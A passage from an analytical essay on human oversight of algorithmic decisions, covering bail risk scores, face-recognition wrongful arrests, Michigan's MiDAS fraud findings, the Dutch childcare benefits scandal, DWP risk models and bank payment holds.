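| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Score recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Score recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

Judges who saw the score agreed with it in 75.5% of cases, compared with 69.9% for judges who didn't see it, so showing the score raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points. An agency that reported only the first figure would greatly exaggerate the software's influence.

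Seeing the score didn't significantly change the judges' rate of false positives, false negatives or errors overall. The score alone would have produced more false positives than the judges did, because it recommended cash bail more often. Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, a language model from 2024, decide from the same facts that the assessment uses, and it was too harsh as well. That test used one older model and a short list of facts, so it is weak evidence of what a newer model could do with the whole case file.

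Whether the judges were better than the score depends partly on how bad each kind of error is. When the outcome measured was new crime, the data favoured judges working alone over the score alone if one unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a crime. At lower ratios, the data did not clearly favour either.

The researchers also looked for cases in which the court should see the score. They found that showing it helped only when the risks of missed court and new crime were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Showing it only in those cases would have prevented about one error in every 100 decisions.

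An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), likewise found little overall effect. It also reported some preliminary evidence that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky, and such opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

### Why the court studies disagree

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly did worse than their tool, while the judges in Dane County did better than theirs. The benchmarks differed, as well as the places and tools.

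| Study | Who decided | What researchers compared them with | What counted against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | Online volunteers | Volunteers without the algorithm, and the algorithm alone | Inaccurate predictions |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Sentencing judges | Sentencing before the tool, and full compliance with it | No single measure, since sentences have several aims |
| Angelova and colleagues | Bail judges | The tool at each judge's own release rate | Misconduct by people they released |
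| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Judges at first hearings | Judges without the score, and the score's own recommendations | Unneeded cash bail, and release followed by misconduct |

The same judge can make fewer errors than a tool on one benchmark and more on another. The judge who released 80 of 100 defendants made 13 errors among them, because 13 got into trouble. If 20 of the 100 would have got into trouble when released, the 20 people she jailed included the other seven and 13 who would have behaved, which brings her total to 26 errors. At its official threshold, the tool recommends jail for 40 people, including 14 of the 20 who would get into trouble. It makes 32 errors, 26 of which are needless detentions. If the tool can recommend jail for only 20 people, as many as she jailed, it identifies nine of those who would get into trouble and makes 22 errors, four fewer than she did.

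In this example, the tool ranks people better than the judge does, but its threshold is too strict. A court that found this should probably change the threshold before it considers replacing the judge. The threshold may also have been too strict in Dane County, where the score recommended cash bail more often than judges chose it. But the score seems to have ranked people poorly too, so a different threshold might not have helped much.

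The quality of the tool therefore also matters. A common measure is the AUC, which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later gets into trouble than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. A tool at the bottom of that range leaves a well-informed judge much more room to improve on it.

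Private information explains some of the remaining disagreement. A judge who knows that a defendant has just lost his home has a reason to override a low predicted risk of missing court. In the mid-Atlantic city, only about one judge in ten used such information well enough to beat the tool. Software also outperformed the judges in Kleinberg's bail simulation, but those judges had never seen its predictions.

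The definition of error matters most at sentencing. Someone who thinks Virginia should imprison fewer people would consider many of the judges' departures mistakes, but someone more concerned about reoffending might defend them.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An older review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies and found lower odds of imprisonment and reoffending where courts used these tools. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. A court that adopted a tool alongside other reforms, for instance, might credit the tool with their effects.

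### Following the score for protection

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk tools. They point to Virginia, where the tool lost influence over time, and to how often judges override such tools. This is somewhat reassuring about automation bias, but frequent overrides don't prove that judges spot bad advice. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode their tool often, usually in the wrong cases.

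Judges may also follow a score for reasons other than trust. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision 30–40% more likely. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges, who could share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

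*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article on bail in Kentucky, reports that adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same. Better information about the defendant can't explain the change, because the recommendation added none.

Elections can instead push judges to follow the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Training judges to understand the software would do little about this, because a judge who knows that a score is weak may still follow it to avoid blame.

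### Checking a face match

A judge can compare a risk score with a case file, but a police operator checking a face search has mainly two photographs. The software chose the second photograph because it resembles the first, so even a wrong match will look similar, and the operator has little other information to help reject it.

People often make mistakes when they review the possible matches that face recognition software suggests. David White and colleagues tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using lists of candidates from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, although highly trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better. The errors included missing the right face as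 well as choosing a wrong one, so the figure isn't a rate of false accusations. Police operators working from doorbell footage have a harder task, because the footage is usually much less clear than passport photographs.

Knowing the software's answer can bias a person's own judgment. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), John Howard and colleagues asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first read that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be the same or different. Reading this changed how much resemblance they required before calling a pair a match, but didn't make them less able to tell faces apart. Telling an operator to look harder may not fix this, because these volunteers were paying attention.

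Neither experiment involved detectives working on a real case. A detective may be more careful because an arrest is at stake, or less careful because she wants to solve the crime.

### Two error rates for the same eight mistakes

In the Western Australian trial of live face recognition, the eight wrong alerts were 0.0009% of about 905,000 scans but 3.8% of the 209 alerts. If the police had scanned another 905,000 people with the same software and received no further alerts, the error rate per scan would have halved, but an officer responding to an alert would have been just as likely to face an innocent person. The rate per alert is therefore the relevant one for testing human review. An officer who accepted every alert without looking would have been right 96% of the time, so a good record in this trial would be almost no evidence that an officer could spot a mistake.

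### What British officers know about a match

British guidance treats a face match as a lead that needs other evidence, but this protects suspects only if investigators know about it. In November 2026 HMICFRS reported that investigators didn't always get the training they needed to understand what face searches can and can't do. Some forces had their own policies and safeguards, while others relied on limited national guidance.

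At about the same time, the Home Office published a survey of 779 Police National Database users, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirements for identification evidence, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this.

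Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the results may not be typical. People interested in the technology might have been more likely to respond, in which case the rest could know even less. If the respondents were typical, about 2,000 of the roughly 6,000 eligible users would be wrong or unsure about the status of a match. Detectives who receive the search results could be worse informed, because most existing guidance and training is for the people who run the searches.

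The inspectors also found that investigators sometimes acted on a possible match without corroborating it. The inspectors couldn't establish whether bias in the software had contributed to any wrongful arrests, and many forces kept too little information to judge how well they used face searches. This makes the small number of known wrongful arrests hard to interpret. Police request more than 300,000 searches a year, so if one in 10,000 led to the arrest of an innocent person, police would make about 30 such arrests a year.

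HMICFRS's 16 recommendations include adding guidance on face searches to national training for investigators, and introducing mandatory training alongside a new national search system by December 2027. Training should reduce the number of officers who mistake a match for evidence, but the passport study gives less reason to expect a short course to make officers good at comparing faces.

### How one wrong match produces more evidence

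In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video with his old driving licence photograph. Detectives then showed six photographs, including one of Williams, to a security contractor, who picked him. She hadn't been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the video. Police held Williams for about 30 hours before releasing him.

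The contractor had compared a photograph of Williams with the same video the software used, so in effect she had repeated the software's comparison. The file seemed to contain two pieces of evidence, a match and an identification, but both were likely to be wrong if the thief looked like Williams.

A line-up can mislead even when the witness saw the crime. Police normally surround the suspect with people who fit the witness's description, so that an innocent suspect doesn't stand out. But if software found the suspect by searching a huge database for the face most like the thief's, an innocent suspect will probably look more like the thief than anyone else in the line-up does. The witness may then choose him because of the same resemblance that produced the software match.

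The way police find a suspect can greatly affect how strong a witness's identification is as evidence. In an invented example, a witness picks the real thief 70% of the time. She picks an innocent man 10% of the time if police suspected him because of an anonymous tip, but 50% of the time if software chose him because he resembles the thief. If the suspect had a 25% chance of being guilty before the line-up, her picking him raises that chance to 70% in the case of the tip, but only to about 32% in the case of the software.

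| Why police suspected him | Chance she picks him if guilty | Chance she picks him if innocent | Chance of guilt after she picks him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous tip | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| Face search | 70% | 50% | 32% |

A jury that heard only about the confident witness would probably treat the two identifications as equally strong. Asking her how sure she is wouldn't reveal the problem, because she may be certain. The defence can explain why her choice is weaker evidence than it seems only if it knows that the case began with a face search.

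In a similar case in Britain, software wrongly matched Alvi Choudhury with a suspect, and police arrested him after an officer compared the images by eye. Many rules on human review require this kind of check before anyone acts on a match. The officer was looking at a face that the software had already presented as a likely match, much like the volunteers who saw labels.

### Detroit's rule on independent evidence

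Williams sued, and Detroit settled the case in June 2024. Under the settlement, police can't arrest someone solely because of a face match, or because of a match followed by a photo line-up. Before they hold a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence that connects the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and to review past cases in which police used a face match to get an arrest warrant.

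The rule addresses the weakness in Williams's case because neither the match nor the contractor's choice would count as independent evidence. A rule that only required another officer to review the photographs might well have allowed the arrest. The EU's two-person check on biometric matches has the same weakness if both people compare the same two images.

Independent evidence is more useful than a second officer's visual check because it tends to go wrong for different reasons. A poor camera angle can lead the software and two officers to the same false match, but it doesn't affect whether the suspect's fingerprints are on the display case or his phone was near the shop. Suppose 50 false matches have passed one officer's visual check. If one innocent person in 20 happens to have another apparent link to the crime, requiring independent evidence would leave two or three of the 50 at risk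 of arrest. A second officer misled by the same resemblance could pass nearly all of them.

A rule requiring corroboration is also easier to enforce. A judge reading a warrant application can see whether it mentions a fingerprint, but she can't tell how carefully an officer looked at a face. British police already have instructions to find corroboration, but inspectors found that some officers skipped it. Someone outside the investigation therefore needs to enforce the rule by refusing an arrest or a warrant when the other evidence is missing.

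Police could still satisfy the rule with weak evidence. A criminal record shouldn't count when the search covers custody photographs, because nearly everyone in the database has been in custody. Living in the same city or being about the same height adds little, since both are true of many innocent people. "Independent" should mean that investigators would have found the evidence without relying on the resemblance, and "reliable" should mean that few innocent people would match it.

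Under the rule, some correct matches will not lead to an arrest. If police can find other evidence against only 60 of every 100 guilty people whom the software correctly identifies, the other 40 avoid arrest, at least for a while. Fewer would avoid it if the rule required only a second look at the match. Most people would accept these missed arrests for shoplifting, but a city might find them harder to accept for a series of violent attacks. The rule limits arrests and line-ups but doesn't stop the investigation, so police could still put the suspect under surveillance or look for more witnesses.

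Detroit's use of face searches fell from 100 in 2023 to nine in 2025. Officers may have stopped running searches that were unlikely to lead to a lawful arrest, which would protect innocent people at an early stage. But the rule may not have caused the fall, and two annual totals can't show how many wrongful arrests Detroit prevented or how many crimes went unsolved. Answering these questions would require the city to publish what happened after each match, including the ones that detectives abandoned.

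A visual check is still useful because an operator can quickly discard the obviously wrong faces on a list, but it shouldn't be the last check before an arrest. Often the easiest independent check is to find out where the suspect was at the time of the crime. Florida officers might not have arrested Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man, over a stolen car if they had made a phone call or looked at his work records.

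## What human review achieves in fraud detection

A bail judge hears from every defendant and has to announce her decision in court. Employees who check for fraud, by contrast, often see only the cases that software has selected, because a benefit agency or bank handles far more claims and payments than its staff could read. The organisation may stop a payment before anyone opens the file, and it may refuse to explain why it chose that case, because an explanation could help fraudsters.

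These conditions limit even an excellent reviewer. She can clear an honest claimant, but she can't undo the week the claimant spent without money, and she never sees the frauds the software missed. Because fraud is rare, most of the people whose files she reviews may be honest, yet the software has flagged them all as suspicious. Much of the public evidence on such reviewers comes from scandals and from agencies that re-examined their own cases, so it is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial like the one in Dane County.

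### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million and replaced a 30-year-old computer system. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit.

1. The software searched up to six years of records for discrepancies, such as wages that an employer had reported and the claimant had not.
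2. It posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and gave her ten days to reply.
3. If she didn't reply, or picked certain multiple-choice answers, it recorded a finding of fraud.
4. It issued a notice that gave her 30 days to protest before the finding became final.
5. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and could take the money from her tax refunds and wages.

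Many of the discrepancies arose because MiDAS wrongly averaged a claimant's earnings over all 13 weeks of a quarter. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks, truthfully reporting no earnings. MiDAS averaged her $6,000 to about $462 a week and treated her as having hidden that amount in each of the seven weeks. Australia's Robodebt scheme later used a similar average.

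Many of the people selected had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to look at their accounts. A later lawsuit, which Gilman recounts, alleged that the agency didn't email, write or phone to tell them about the questionnaire, often sent the notice to the wrong address, and left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered. If these allegations are true, the agency labelled people as frauds for not answering a questionnaire they hadn't seen.

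The consequences Gilman describes include penalties of more than $187,000, lost homes and attempted suicides. Her article gives the number of bankruptcies as more than 1,000 in one place and more than 11,000 in another, so neither figure is safe to rely on.

In 2016, Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that its automated system, MiDAS, had flagged as fraud. It found no fraud in 20,965 of the reviewed cases, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, called for a review of all the cases.

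### What Michigan's investigators added

The agency completed the larger review in August 2017. The review covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and it separated those the computer had made alone from those that had also gone to an investigator. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports the results.

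| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The figures don't prove that the investigators halved the error rate. The agency doesn't say how it chose the cases for investigators. If it sent them the cases with the strongest evidence, fewer findings would have been wrong even if the investigators had approved everything. The table also counts only findings of fraud, so it omits anyone whom an investigator cleared. Clearing 20,000 other people would have prevented far more harm than clearing 500, but the table would be the same in either case.

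The 44% is still alarming. Nearly 10,000 cases involved an investigator and still ended in a fraud finding that the agency later withdrew. Missing documents may explain some of them. Government Technology quotes a 2014 report by CSG, a contractor on the project, saying that the agency had assigned two employees to earned-income cases transferred from the old system. The original documents for these cases were often no longer available. Without records such as payslips, an investigator has little to check the computer's findings against.

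In most of the cases the agency reversed, the claimant had received money she wasn't entitled to but hadn't intended to defraud anyone. The headline error rates therefore overstate how often the computer was wrong about overpayments. But these cases strengthen the argument for human review, because whether an overpayment involved fraud depends on what the claimant knew and intended. A mismatch in wage records might justify billing her for the overpayment, but it can't justify penalizing her for lying unless someone has asked her about it.

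Appeals gave claimants a better chance, but few used them. By the agency's count, appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions that reached them, partly because hearings brought out facts the agency hadn't known. Gilman quotes one judge who thought the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". By 2014 there were enough such cases to warn the agency that something was wrong with the system, but it continued the automatic findings until August 2015. It was also collecting $69 million a year in penalties, compared with $3 million before.

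### The Michigan lawsuits

In February 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to end automatic fraud findings and have a person review each allegation. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) presents this as putting its existing practice in writing. The legislature passed a law that year requiring human involvement. The state also refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

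Compensation took longer. A class action against the agency ended in a $20 million settlement in 2024, nearly a decade after the automatic findings stopped. Another class action, on behalf of people who had to repay benefits before their appeals ended, led to a $55 million settlement that was still awaiting final approval in April 2025.

The plaintiffs in a third case, Cahoo, also sued the contractors and individual officials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* that two companies, CSG and FAST, had played key roles in building the system. According to Gilman, two contractors settled for a total of $180,000.

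The last two officials escaped liability in 2023 through qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they broke a clearly established legal right. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the text of the appeal ruling, explains that the case had shrunk to four claimants whose benefits had already ended. The agency had sent them questionnaires and notices months or years before it took their money, and no earlier case had established that such a procedure was inadequate. The court didn't decide whether the forms were constitutional. The ruling lists up to five stages at which claimants could challenge a finding, from a request to the agency to a state court, but hardly anyone did.

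Human review hasn't ended the disputes in Michigan either. In litigation still ongoing in 2025, claimants alleged that the agency had breached the 2017 settlement and was improperly freezing benefits.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands helps parents pay for childcare, covering up to 90% of the cost for those on low incomes. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications for this support an official would check by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the official received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

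Britain's DWP also withholds information from its reviewers, but in its case they don't know which requests the model rated as risky. An official who knows that a family was rated high-risk, but not why, can't test the suspicion. One of the factors in the Dutch model was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. If an official had known that nationality raised a score, she might have discounted the score or objected. Gilman cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely to come under suspicion.

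Officials also started from a false idea of how common fraud was. A parliamentary inquiry criticised an attitude of mistrust based on the assumption that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. An official who started from that assumption could weigh the evidence correctly and still strongly suspect an honest parent. For example, if a parent produced a contract that honest parents were five times as likely as fraudsters to have, the official should still put the chance of fraud at 44%. If the true share of fraud among such parents were 5%, the chance would be only about 1%.

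More accurate reviewers could not have prevented all the harm, because the authority punished small errors severely. For years it reclaimed the whole benefit when a parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution, or could not prove she had, and the courts accepted this until 2019. A reviewer who correctly found one missing receipt could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros.

Some accusations did not come from the model. In some cases, officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents because the parents used a childcare agency that was under suspicion, without first assessing each family. These were human decisions, so a right to a human decision would not have stopped them, though Gilman presents the scandal mainly as a failure of an algorithm.

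The authority wrongly accused as many as 30,000 parents. They had to prove their innocence but struggled to find out what evidence was missing from their files. More than 1,600 children from affected families went into care, though that number doesn't show how many would have gone into care anyway. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised victims €30,000 each, which many waited a long time to receive.

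### Why a court stopped SyRI

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was separate from the system behind the childcare scandal, though people often confuse the two. SyRI let Dutch public bodies combine their records on matters such as work, tax, benefits, debts and housing to look for possible fraud in a particular area, usually a poor neighbourhood. The software compared the combined records with a risk model while names were still encrypted. Government analysts then examined the matches before sending agencies risk reports on people worth investigating.

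In February 2020, the district court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It reached this decision even though the government could argue that SyRI only helped people decide where to look, since officials were involved before and after each risk report and nobody lost a benefit because of a report alone.

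The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology to pursue it. But a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even though it imposed no penalty. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, and the legislation did not require it to tell people that they were the subject of a report. The court could not check whether the system singled people out because of their income or migrant background. It concluded that the legislation failed to strike a fair balance between preventing fraud and protecting privacy.

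The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because it could find a violation without answering that question. The government did not appeal. A person challenging a fraud flag may therefore be able to show that a secret selection system violates her rights without having to prove that the official who read the flag simply accepted it.

### Housing benefit and Universal Credit in Britain

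DWP gives every housing benefit recipient a risk score and sends lists of selected claimants to local councils, which review their claims, as Counsel explains. The Guardian reported in 2024 that about two-thirds of the claims flagged as high-risk over three years were legitimate, based on figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Councils had therefore reviewed more than 200,000 people's claims unnecessarily. A pilot had suggested that nearly two-thirds of flagged claims would be wrong.

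The result was much worse than DWP expected, but a tool that is right a third of the time may still be far better than picking claims at random. The figure can also be read as evidence for human involvement, because it exists only because council staff checked the claims and found them in order. Review seems to have protected these claimants from losing money, though not from the worry and paperwork of a check. The figure doesn't show how many honest claimants the councils failed to clear.

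The Universal Credit advances model gives rare evidence of the financial value of review. DWP once required applicants to attend a face-to-face meeting before getting an advance. The National Audit Office estimated that people made about 100,000 fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in the first year and a half after DWP opened online applications. According to Trendall, annual losses had fallen to between zero and £60 million by 2024–25.

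Most of the improvement came from other controls. Staff refused roughly 7,000 requests after the model flagged them, which saved less than £5 million over three years, or at most about £700 per request. DWP has not said what the model cost. The model may also deter some fraudsters from applying, which the savings figure would not capture. But DWP would need better evidence than this to justify delays to honest claimants.

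Review also helped reveal the model's bias. Staff refused flagged requests from older people less often, so DWP could see that the model was selecting too many of them. DWP's findings on nationality are harder to interpret. The model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but staff refused about the same share of flagged requests from each group. DWP can reasonably say that a flag predicted refusal about equally well for both.

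Honest foreign nationals still face delays more often. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals and 227 of every 10,000 from others, and staff refuse one in ten flagged requests from each group. Staff then approve, after a delay, 90 requests from UK nationals and 204 from the others. The comparison also assumes that staff judge both groups fairly. If they refused foreign nationals too readily, their mistakes would make the model look more accurate than it was. DWP lacks the data to make this comparison for characteristics such as race. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

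### Is choosing whom to check a decision?

In October 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims its AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The minister gave none of these figures, replying that no AI or machine-learning model refers claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

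The accuracy of the reply depends on the word "directly". The advances model sends requests to an employee who decides whether to pay, and DWP may not regard that as an investigation. If so, the reply is accurate, but it gives Parliament very little information about the people whose payments were delayed while the employee reviewed their requests.

By November, DWP was openly using a model in a live test. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the model helps choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether someone is receiving the right amount. Staff decide what happens to each claim. Sarah Healey, DWP's most senior official, said that existing safeguards would apply and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly.

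The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a good argument that selecting a claim for review isn't the same as deciding it. Staff can't review every claim, and a better way of choosing which ones to review would spare honest people from unnecessary checks. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the test, says only 21% of reviews find a payment error. At that rate, DWP has to review about 4,760 claims to find 1,000 errors, and about 3,760 of those claims are correct. If a model doubled the rate to 42%, DWP would find the same 1,000 errors in about 2,380 reviews, and only about 1,380 of the claims reviewed would be correct.

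Critics reply that those reviews can themselves be stressful and intrusive, and the Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and non-UK nationals. A claimant may have to find months of bank statements and explain a gift from her mother while her neighbour, whose finances are identical, is not reviewed. Staff decide the outcome of her review, but none of them decided that she should be reviewed.

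Whether selecting a claim for review counts as a decision about the claimant should depend on how it affects her. If an employee glances at the file and closes it without contacting anyone, no meaningful decision has been made about the claimant. If she must produce documents or lose her income, the selection has imposed a real burden on her, and the department should be able to justify it. If her money stops, the selection is plainly a decision about her. DWP used to suspend Universal Credit claims routinely when its technology flagged them. The news report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* says the department stopped doing this after feedback from claimants and elected representatives. Ending routine suspensions made the software's errors much less harmful without requiring it to become more accurate.

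How an agency selects claims for review can also distort what it believes about fraud. Suppose two towns each have 10,000 claimants, 200 of whom are receiving the wrong amount. An agency reviews a random 2,000 claims in the first town and 500 in the second, and its reviewers make no mistakes. They find 40 errors in the first town and ten in the second. If the agency then trains a model that treats every unreviewed claim as correct, people in the first town will look four times as risky, and the agency will send even more reviewers there. Even perfect reviewers can't correct this, because they see only the claims they are given. To find the errors its selections miss, the agency has to review some claims at random, in equal proportions everywhere.

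DWP argues that it can't reveal everything about its models. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that Peter Schofield, then DWP's most senior official, warned a parliamentary committee that publishing too much could help fraudsters. This is a good reason to hide the exact factors and thresholds, but not how often the flags are wrong, because a fraudster can't use that information to forge a better document. In PublicTechnology's *Parliament pushes DWP for info on impact of AI on benefit claims*, MPs asked the department to consider reporting how many legitimate claims its models had delayed or reduced, and whose claims they were. Spencer's question partly overlapped with this request.

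Banks will soon help select benefit claimants too. The Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* announced the first notice requiring banks to flag accounts that suggest a claimant has too much in savings or has stayed abroad too long. DWP says that a flag isn't a sign of wrongdoing and that it can't decide anyone's entitlement on this information alone. This rule is similar to Detroit's requirement for evidence beyond a face match. It should protect a woman whose account briefly holds her late father's estate, if staff look for other evidence. Powers introduced with the scheme also let DWP recover some debts from people's accounts without a court order, so mistakes could be expensive. In *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, the Public Accounts Committee calls on the department to report each year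 how often it uses the new powers and with what effect.

### South Africa's automatic grant checks

South Africa used bank data to refuse people a grant, not just to select them for a check. Its Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in 2020, pays R370 a month, about $23, to people with almost no other means of support. Under regulations from April 2022, people could apply only online. In many cases, automated checks of their bank accounts and government records determined whether they got the money.

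The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes two problems with the checks. The system could treat any deposit as income, even a loan or money that the applicant was holding for someone else, and the government databases were out of date and full of errors. Unsuccessful applicants could appeal, but again only online. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Some of the fall came from people who no longer qualified, but the government had little means of telling them apart from people who were wrongly refused.

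The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. In January 2025, the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It also found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. In Gaffley's reading, the ruling doesn't make automated decisions unlawful in themselves, but it requires the government to monitor them and ensure they meet constitutional standards.

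A person could have corrected many of the errors by asking what a deposit was for. The work would have been substantial but feasible. If a million refused applicants asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, about 90 full-time employees could finish in a year. But reviewers would need a way to hear from applicants without smartphones, or they would miss many of the poorest people. They would also need the authority to accept an applicant's explanation when it contradicted the database.

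The government appealed, and as of August 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so applicants can't yet count on the ruling to change how the government treats them.

### When a bank blocks a payment

A bank has a better reason than a benefit agency to act before anyone reviews a case, because stolen money moves quickly. Banks also process too many payments for staff to check them all. If a bank handles ten million payments a day and its software flags one in 1,000, reviewing the 10,000 flagged payments at six minutes each would take about 130 people a full working day. Checking every payment would take more than 130,000 people. Software therefore has to select payments for review, and the bank decides which ones to hold and how quickly someone reviews them.

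Let *p* be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if it goes through, *h* the harm that each hour of delay does to an honest customer, and *t* the number of hours before a reviewer releases it. If reviewers make no mistakes, holding the payment does more good than harm when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*ht*.

A £1,000 payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent has an expected loss of £100. If an hour's delay costs an honest customer the equivalent of £5, the bank can justify holding the payment for about 22 hours. If she is about to lose a flat because her deposit hasn't arrived, each hour does much more harm, and the bank may be able to justify only an hour or two. An automatic block can therefore be reasonable at noon but unjustified by the next morning, even if the bank has learned nothing new about the payment. A bank that wants to block payments automatically should pay for reviewers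 at night and at weekends too.

Since October 2024, UK banks have been allowed to delay a payment for longer, up to four business days, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. They normally have to tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and what she can do. This makes review useful because she can phone and say, for example, that she has met the builder she is paying. Her word isn't always enough, since scammers coach their victims to lie to the bank, but a trained employee may notice that someone is prompting her, which a tick-box form would miss.

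Customers find it much harder to be heard when the bank suspects *them*. Bank employees in the UK who suspect money laundering must report it internally, and a designated officer decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency. The bank may ask the agency for consent before making a payment, and the agency has seven working days to respond. If the agency refuses, the bank normally has to wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that period. An employee who tells the customer about the report may commit the crime of "tipping off". American law also forbids banks from telling customers about such reports.

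At least one person, and often more, is closely involved in this process, but reviewers can't show the customer what worries them and ask her to explain it, which would be their most useful source of information. They can only ask ordinary questions about a payment, without revealing the report. The legal standard makes their task harder still, because suspicion requires only a possibility that is more than fanciful. An officer could correctly report 100 customers, most of whom turned out to be honest. An officer who fails to report a real suspicion may also commit a crime, while the law generally protects one who reports an innocent person in good faith. Reviewers will therefore naturally prefer to report when in doubt, and more training won't change that.

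The EU's AI Act offers little help because it exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk rules. Courts can examine a bank's suspicion afterwards, but they are slow. In the English case of *Shah v HSBC*, a customer said he had lost more than $300 million after his bank delayed several payments to report them. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that the bank might have to prove at trial that its staff really had been suspicious, though the law did not require their suspicion to be correct. The High Court found in 2012 that they had been suspicious, and the customer lost.

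Most customers need something quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. A UK customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is independent of the banks and can accept some evidence in confidence. This is a sensible way to deal with secrecy, because someone outside the bank can examine evidence that the customer can't see. But the ombudsman only reviews the case after the bank has frozen the account, and if the decision takes months, it comes too late for a customer who needs the money for food.

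After a later review, the bank can unfreeze the account, refund charges and pay compensation. It also has to correct what it has told others. UK banks share warnings about suspected fraudsters through a database run by Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation, and a warning can stay there for up to six years. If the bank unfreezes a customer's account but leaves the warning in place, the next bank's software may flag her too, and its reviewer will see what looks like independent evidence of fraud.

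## Who answers for a wrong decision

A bank that unfreezes a customer's account has corrected its mistake, but it may not have told her what went wrong, compensated her for the rent payment she missed or found out whose fault it was. Accountability includes several duties, and different people are often best placed to meet them. For example, a reviewer can explain why she upheld a fraud flag, but she can't retrain the model.

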